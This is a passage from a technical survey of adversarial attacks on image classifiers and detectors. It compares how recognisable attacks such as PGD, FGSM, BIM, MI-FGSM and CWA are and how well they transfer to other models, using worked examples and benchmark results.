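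PGD and Carlini-Wagner L-infinity have different profiles here even though both had a budget of 16/255. Souri and colleagues conclude that attacks target different parts of the network. Their evidence is indirect, because a large gradient means that changing a filter's weights would change the loss a lot, which doesn't prove that the filter caused the error. Sorting the filters also hides whether two attacks with similar profiles involve the same filters.

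The model's confidence in the wrong class could explain part of the difference. If only two classes matter, the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight is proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. An attack that stops at the decision boundary leaves p_y near 0.5, while one that keeps raising the loss brings it close to 0. If nothing else changed, every gradient would be about twice as large for the second attack. This alone can't easily explain why DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner L2 have differently shaped profiles, since both should stop near the boundary. But an experiment that matched the attacks for both perturbation size and confidence would be much more convincing.

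*Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2024) is the later conference version. Its abstract still includes the recognition result but no claim about saliency. It describes many attacks with the same constraints as having "similar downstream impact on the models they attack".

### Easy to recognise, but nearly the same

Recognition accuracy measures how consistently two attacks differ rather than how much. In the three-value classifier used earlier, the perturbations from FGSM and from the PGD run that stopped early pointed in almost the same direction and caused the same error. A recogniser could still separate them just by checking whether every value changed by the same amount, as it does under FGSM.

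Perturbations from the same attack can also differ widely. On ordinary networks, two PGD runs from different random starts can produce perturbations at right angles to each other. A recogniser has to label both "PGD", so it must learn to ignore the difference in direction and find something they share, such as the distribution of step sizes.

Recognisers can detect the size of a perturbation. Guo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 300 classes, one for each combination of three attacks, five attacked models and 20 settings. On ImageNet, it identified the exact combination for 94.15% of FGSM examples, 63.45% of PGD examples and 26.05% of Carlini-Wagner examples. The FGSM settings differed only in the budget ε, so the network must have inferred it from the image. PGD's budget is harder to infer because many of its changes are smaller than the limit. The Carlini-Wagner settings were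 values of the confidence parameter κ, which affects the perturbation's size only indirectly.

Perturbation size also affects how well recognisers identify the attack algorithm. Ambati and colleagues' recogniser correctly identified 74.9% of FGSM examples at a budget of 2 brightness levels and 94.5% at 16. It mostly confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, which all make very small changes. Dotter and colleagues also found DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner hard to separate, and the two were among the hardest classes to identify on Tiny ImageNet when the recogniser had only estimates of the perturbations.

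One explanation is that minimum-norm attacks stop in similar places and so produce similar perturbations. Another is that their perturbations are too faint to see. Results on CIFAR-10 favour the second explanation, because the recogniser identified DeepFool 99.9% of the time and Carlini-Wagner L2 98.6% of the time when given the true perturbations.

Guo and colleagues could also identify the attacked model for 97.84% of their ImageNet examples, although they had some difficulty telling VGG16 from VGG19, which have very similar designs. Being able to tell two attacks apart is therefore not enough to make them fundamentally different. By that standard, PGD against a ResNet-18 and PGD against a ResNet-50 would be different attacks.

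### Which clues the studies ruled out

Several studies checked whether their recognisers had found a shortcut. The table lists the main checks.

| Possible shortcut | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which images an attack can fool | Wang and colleagues kept only images that every attack fooled | Recognition still worked |
| Which wrong label the attack produces | Nicholson and Emanuele compared PGD with Square Attack | The labels had similar distributions |
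| Image quality | Nicholson and Emanuele plotted two measures of distortion | No obvious clusters |
| Perturbation size | Dotter and colleagues grouped perturbations by size | Inconclusive |
| Which model the attack was aimed at | Ambati and colleagues trained on one model's examples and tested on another's | Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points |

PGD and Square Attack mostly produced the same wrong labels. For pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, the most common wrong label was the same for both attacks. This is persuasive evidence that the recogniser did not rely on features of the wrong class to tell the attacks apart, as it could have if each attack tended to produce different wrong labels. The two attacks therefore tend to cause the same errors by making recognisably different changes.

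The check on image quality is weaker. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted the mean squared error of each attacked image against SSIM, the structural similarity measure described earlier, and looked for clusters by eye. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out image quality as a clue. FGSM should have a mean squared error close to ε² at each budget. Each budget is twice the previous one, so the error should grow fourfold from one to the next. A network could use this pattern even if 17 overlapping classes hide it on a plot.

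Wang and colleagues also identified attacks less accurately at smaller limits, though accuracy remained good. They tried L2 limits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and L-infinity limits of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. They attribute the decline to having less training data, because all the attacks succeeded on fewer images. Fainter perturbations could have the same effect, and training on equal numbers of images at every limit would help to separate the two explanations.

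None of these studies reports a comparison in which the perturbations had equal realized norms. A researcher could match the norm for each image, as in the L1 experiments described earlier, and then train the recogniser again. Matching one norm would leave other clues about size, such as the share of values at the limit, so two further tests would help:

- Shuffle the values within each perturbation. This destroys any pattern in the picture but preserves every change's size. A recogniser that still works must be using the sizes.
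- Replace every change with its sign. This removes the differences in size among the changes and keeps the pattern of increases and decreases. A recogniser that still works must be using the arrangement.

Testing a recogniser on attack settings absent from its training data would show whether it has learned to identify the algorithm or only one configuration of it. For example, a recogniser trained on PGD with 100 small steps could be tested on PGD with 20 large steps, or with early stopping. Testing on examples from a different software library would also be useful, given how much versions of the same attack differed in AttackBench. Dotter and colleagues generated their examples with CleverHans, and Wang and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but neither study tested its recogniser on examples from another library.

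The closest thing to such a test is by Ambati and colleagues, who withheld some attacks from training and had the recogniser identify only their family (gradient-based, decision-based or universal). It was right 57.2% of the time, above the 33% expected from guessing among three families but far below the 84.72% it achieved on attacks it had been trained on.

More recent work aims to depend less on knowing the attack in advance. According to *SHERLOC* (2026), earlier recognition methods are typically tailored to Lp-bounded attacks and rely on strong assumptions about how the attacker optimises. The paper proposes a statistical framework that infers an attacker's properties from observed attacks and is designed to work across different types of attack and model.

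## Do attacks with the same bound transfer equally well to other models?

Attacks with the same bound can transfer very differently. A transfer attack uses one model, the surrogate, to make an image meant to fool another, the target. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks by making adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, all under an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The average success rate over eight models, including the ResNet-50, was 32% for PGD and 96% for OPS, a transfer attack from 2025.

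### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Two models trained for the same task often share the broad shape of their loss but differ in the details. An attack that takes many steps can exploit details that exist only in the surrogate.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the surrogate's loss rises by 4a + 3b − 50ab, and FGSM misses the best corner of the L-infinity ball. Suppose the target has the same gradient at the original image but no curvature, so its loss rises by 4a + 3b.

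| Attack | Perturbation | Rise in loss, surrogate | Rise in loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| PGD, best run | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

PGD is three times as effective as FGSM on the surrogate model but one seventh as effective on the target. If the target had the same curvature as the surrogate, PGD would be more effective than FGSM on both.

### One step against many

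Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the best-known early comparison in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used four ImageNet networks of the Inception family, 1,000 images and a bound of 16 brightness levels. They took the images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and defined the transfer rate as the share of these that the target got wrong. They also reported each network's error rate on all the attacked images. The table averages their results over the four surrogates and the 12 surrogate-target pairs.

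| Attack | Error rate, surrogate | Transfer rate | Error rate, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.8% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| BIM | 76.0% | 38.8% | 46.2% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 99.5% | 11.9% | 30.8% |

The ranking of attacks reverses between the surrogate and the target. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters and concluded that one-step attacks were best for black-box use.

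FGSM's lead over BIM is 15 points in transfer rate but less than 5 in the target's error rate. BIM fools more images on the surrogate, so its transfer rate includes some harder images that FGSM's leaves out. The error rates also include the roughly 22% of images that these networks misclassify without any attack, which narrows the gap. The error rate is the more relevant measure for an attacker who sends every image to the target. But FGSM keeps a clear lead, with an average error rate of 26% against BIM's 17%, under a stricter test that counts an error only if the correct label is not among the target's five most likely.

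FGSM's perturbations also usually have a larger L2 norm than BIM's, so size may explain some of its advantage.

### Momentum

A year later, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found a way to take many steps without losing transfer. Their attack, MI-FGSM, adds up the gradients from all its steps and moves along the signs of the total:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_t, y)‖₁

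x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The attack starts from the original image with the accumulated gradient g set to 0. Its step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so it can't leave the ε-ball. Each gradient is divided by its L1 norm so that one large gradient doesn't dominate the sum. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 0, the attack is the same as BIM. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best at about μ = 1, where g is a plain sum of the normalized gradients.

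Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over five steps are proportional to 3, −1, 2, −1 and 1, and each step changes the pixel by ε/5. BIM uses the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixel up, down, up, down and up, leaving it ε/5 above its original value. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 4, 3 and then 4, so it moves the pixel up every time, leaving it ε above its original value.

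The researchers tested the attacks with a bound of 16 brightness levels, using ten steps for BIM and MI-FGSM, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. The table gives average success rates in percent. For the last column, they averaged the logits of three ordinary networks, attacked the combination and tested the resulting images on a fourth.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks | Fourth network, three surrogates |
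|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 40.1 |
| BIM | 99.5 | 24.2 | 7.0 | 57.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 78.8 |

Adding momentum to BIM roughly doubles how often its adversarial examples fool other models, without lowering its success rate on the surrogate. BIM with momentum won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

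The advice to use one-step attacks does not hold for the three surrogates in the last column, where BIM transfers much better than FGSM. This fits the overfitting explanation, because averaging three networks reduces the effect of any one network's quirks. In the two-pixel example, a second surrogate whose loss rises by 4a + 3b + 50ab would cancel the bend in the first one's loss. PGD on the average loss would then go to (0.1, 0.1), the best corner for the target. BIM sometimes transfers better even with one surrogate. Its examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 37.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for FGSM's.

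Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for MI-FGSM's success. Its steadier direction may carry it past regions where only the surrogate makes errors, or its perturbations may transfer better because they have a larger L2 norm, as in the one-pixel example. Momentum also helped under an L2 bound, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because MI-FGSM's perturbations may still have been larger than BIM's. Each of the T steps had length ε/T, so an attack could reach the bound only if all its steps pointed the same way, and MI-FGSM's steps vary less in direction than BIM's.

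### How far past the boundary

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually somewhere else. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that, along the attack direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. If the second boundary is farther from the image, a perturbation has to be about 20% longer than the minimum to cross both. For an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63, which raises the extra length to 38%.

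Fast-gradient perturbations of length 5 go well past all these boundaries, and 95% of them transferred between two fully connected networks. A search that stayed inside the region where the surrogate is exactly linear found smaller perturbations, but only 17% of them transferred.

The Carlini-Wagner parameter κ is the lead the attack aims to give the wrong class, so it sets how far past the decision boundary the attack goes. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 4a − 3b on the surrogate model and by 1.1 − 3a − 4b on the target model.

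| Attack on the surrogate | Perturbation | L2 norm | Lead on the surrogate | Lead on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.15 | (0.184, 0.138) | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.004 |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.30 |

All three perturbations point in the same direction, so the first fails on the target and the third succeeds easily only because their lengths differ. A comparison between Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 and PGD at full budget therefore can't show that PGD finds more transferable directions. Dong and colleagues left attacks like Carlini-Wagner out of their experiments for a similar reason, since they don't directly control the distance.

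A fairer test would raise κ separately for each image until the perturbation's norm matches PGD's. Using the same κ for every model would not work, because κ is measured in logits. If all the surrogate's logits were doubled, κ = 0.15 would push the example only half as far past the boundary.

### Matched settings on ImageNet

Papers on transfer attacks used different settings, so several groups have since built benchmarks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implemented more than 30 attacks in one framework. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, cover more than a hundred. They found some attacks fail to beat established baselines under the same settings, and suspect earlier comparisons were unfair.

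Their standard test for attacks that change how the gradient is used has a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255 (FGSM takes one full step). Their overall averages include the surrogate, which makes iterative attacks seem to transfer better than they do, so the table shows success rates (in percent) for the surrogate and the other models separately.

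| Attack | Surrogate | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 83.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 |

FGSM still transfers better than BIM to all 12 other models, but the gradient relevance attack (GRA) transfers better than both of these older attacks by a much wider margin. Compared with BIM, GRA scores two points lower on the surrogate and 54 points higher on the other convolutional networks.

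VMI-FGSM adds a correction to MI-FGSM that pulls each gradient towards the average gradient of nearby images. Computing that average takes extra gradient computations, so each step takes more computation than a step of MI-FGSM or BIM. Giving BIM more steps would probably not make it transfer as well, because Dong and colleagues found that its transfer success gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from one to ten.

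One of the five defences, an adversarially trained network, misclassified 39.7% of BIM's images and 40.6% of MI-FGSM's. Errors that the network makes without any attack probably account for much of both figures.

### PGD, APGD and CWA on image detectors

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (*RAID*, 2025) compared three attacks on detectors that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. They created adversarial images by attacking six detectors together, tested those images on a seventh, and repeated this so that each detector was the target once. The attacks were PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which is designed to transfer from groups of models and is unrelated to Carlini-Wagner. All three started from the original image, took ten steps and used the same step-size settings.

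The researchers use an unusual measure of attack success, the percentage by which a detector's AUROC falls. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI-generated image a higher score than a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An attack that reduces a perfect detector to guessing therefore scores 50%, and a score of 100% means that the detector ranks every real image above every generated one.

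| Budget | PGD | APGD | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

APGD leads PGD by 1.2 to 1.5 points at every budget. This is a small difference, since PGD's result on a single detector had a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points across random starts. CWA beats PGD on all seven detectors at the two smaller budgets, by an average of 15 points at 8/255 and 8 points at 16/255.

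At 32/255 the three averages are close, mainly because CWA did poorly on one detector, a linear classifier on top of the image model CLIP. CWA scored 70.9% on that detector and PGD scored 88.9%. On the other six, CWA averaged 92.6% and PGD 88.7%. CWA had scored 90.6% on the CLIP detector at 8/255, so the larger budget made its transfer to that detector worse.

PGD's settings can matter more than the choice between these attacks. In a tuning experiment at 8/255, PGD scored 64.8% with a step size of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. This 25-point spread is wider than CWA's lead at the same budget. Eddoubi and colleagues chose the step sizes that suited PGD and kept them for the other two attacks, so the comparison probably favours PGD if it favours any of them.

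*TransferBench* (Brau and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ensemble attacks in 17 settings. Averaging the surrogates' losses worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods, except for CWA, which did better at the smaller budgets.

### Equal budgets and equal success rates

Dai and colleagues compare transfer attacks in two ways. They measure how often each attack succeeds at a fixed ε, and they measure how much each attack changes the image when ε is adjusted so that the attacks succeed equally often.

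Their own method, ST, modifies an existing attack so that fewer values should end up at the limit. It adds a penalty λ‖δ‖_∞ to the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner's first L-infinity attack did poorly with a similar penalty, but ST avoids working with the norm directly by using the identity

λ‖δ‖_∞ = max over ‖v‖₁ ≤ λ of Σᵢ vᵢδᵢ

At each step, ST subtracts v from the original attack's direction, moves δ along the result, and projects δ into the budget. It then moves v towards the large entries of δ and projects v into the L1 ball of radius λ. As a result, v pulls back the values that have changed most.

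The next table gives results at ε = 16/255. MDCSMEF averages gradients over nearby images and gives each pixel value its own step size, which can only shrink. The third column is calculated from the average PSNRs that Dai and colleagues report. A lower LPIPS means less visible distortion.

| Attack | Average success | L2 norm relative to PGD | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 1.00 | 0.155 |
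| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 1.21 | 0.289 |
| MI-FGSM with ST | 44.2% | 0.90 | 0.198 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 1.06 | 0.214 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 83.0% | 1.01 | 0.199 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 1.32 | 0.293 |

These numbers help with the question Dong and colleagues left open. MI-FGSM's perturbations are about 21% longer than PGD's, which could explain some of its advantage. But MI-FGSM with ST has shorter perturbations than PGD and still succeeds more often. MDCSMEF with ST matches PGD in both ε and L2 norm, and its success rate is 51 points higher, so most of that gap must come from how the attack changes the image.

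The averages understate the difference in transfer because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50. If both attacks always fool ResNet-50, their average success rates on the other seven models are about 22% for PGD and 81% for MDCSMEF with ST.

At equal ε, PGD is the least visible attack in the table as measured by LPIPS, but it also fails most often. Dai and colleagues report that a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise found almost all of 23 transfer attacks more visible than PGD at 16/255. However, the stronger attacks need much smaller budgets to match PGD's 32% success rate, and Dai and colleagues found them less visible than PGD at those budgets.

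To reach an average success rate of about 50%, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needs 6/255. ST lowers the budget MI-FGSM needs to 20/255 but doesn't change MDCSMEF's.

Comparing attacks at equal ε makes sense when a rule fixes the allowed change, as on a leaderboard, while an attacker who can choose any ε and wants to avoid notice is better served by a comparison at equal success. Results at equal success depend on the chosen success rate, since a weak attack may never reach a high one within a reasonable budget. Dai and colleagues measured visibility with formulas instead of human viewers. They also chose λ for each attack on the same 1,000 images they used for the final scores, which probably makes ST's image quality look better than it is.

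### The surrogate, the target and the images

The choice of surrogate can affect transfer far more than the choice of attack. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran PGD at 16/255 on one detector at a time and tested the resulting images on the other six. The table compares the effect of changing the surrogate with that of switching between PGD, APGD and CWA.

| What changes | Success on a CLIP-based detector | Success on a ResNet-50 detector |
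|---|---|---|
| The single surrogate, always with PGD | 0.6% to 95.3% | 3.6% to 99.3% |
| The attack, always with six surrogates | 97.6% to 98.1% | 73.5% to 95.0% |

Examples made on one CLIP-based detector transferred well to the other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected two detectors built on ResNet-50. Examples made on those two were similarly weak against most of the CLIP-based detectors. Attacking six detectors at once works well mainly because the attacker doesn't need to know which family the target belongs to.

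Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. Examples made on one of the ResNet-50 detectors succeeded 90.8% of the time against a detector built on ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, but examples made on the ConvNeXt detector succeeded only 7.7% of the time against the ResNet-50 one. Success also depends heavily on the target. Eddoubi and colleagues tested the same set of images, made on all seven detectors at 16/255, against nine new detectors, and the success rate ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%.

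There is less evidence about how the source images affect transfer. The closest test in *RAID* repeated the six-surrogate PGD attack on images from 11 other generators. Average success at 16/255 fell from 81.7% to 77.6%, a drop larger than APGD's lead over PGD but smaller than CWA's. On the most resistant detector, success fell from 54.7% to 39.8%. These are averages over groups of images, so individual images could differ much more.

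For some pairs of models, changing the attack may not improve transfer. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A quadratic model can classify the digits from this pattern alone, but a linear model can't use it. After retraining, small changes still fooled each model, but the changes that fooled one had no effect on the other. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models, and the linear model's gradient doesn't indicate which perturbation fools the quadratic model.
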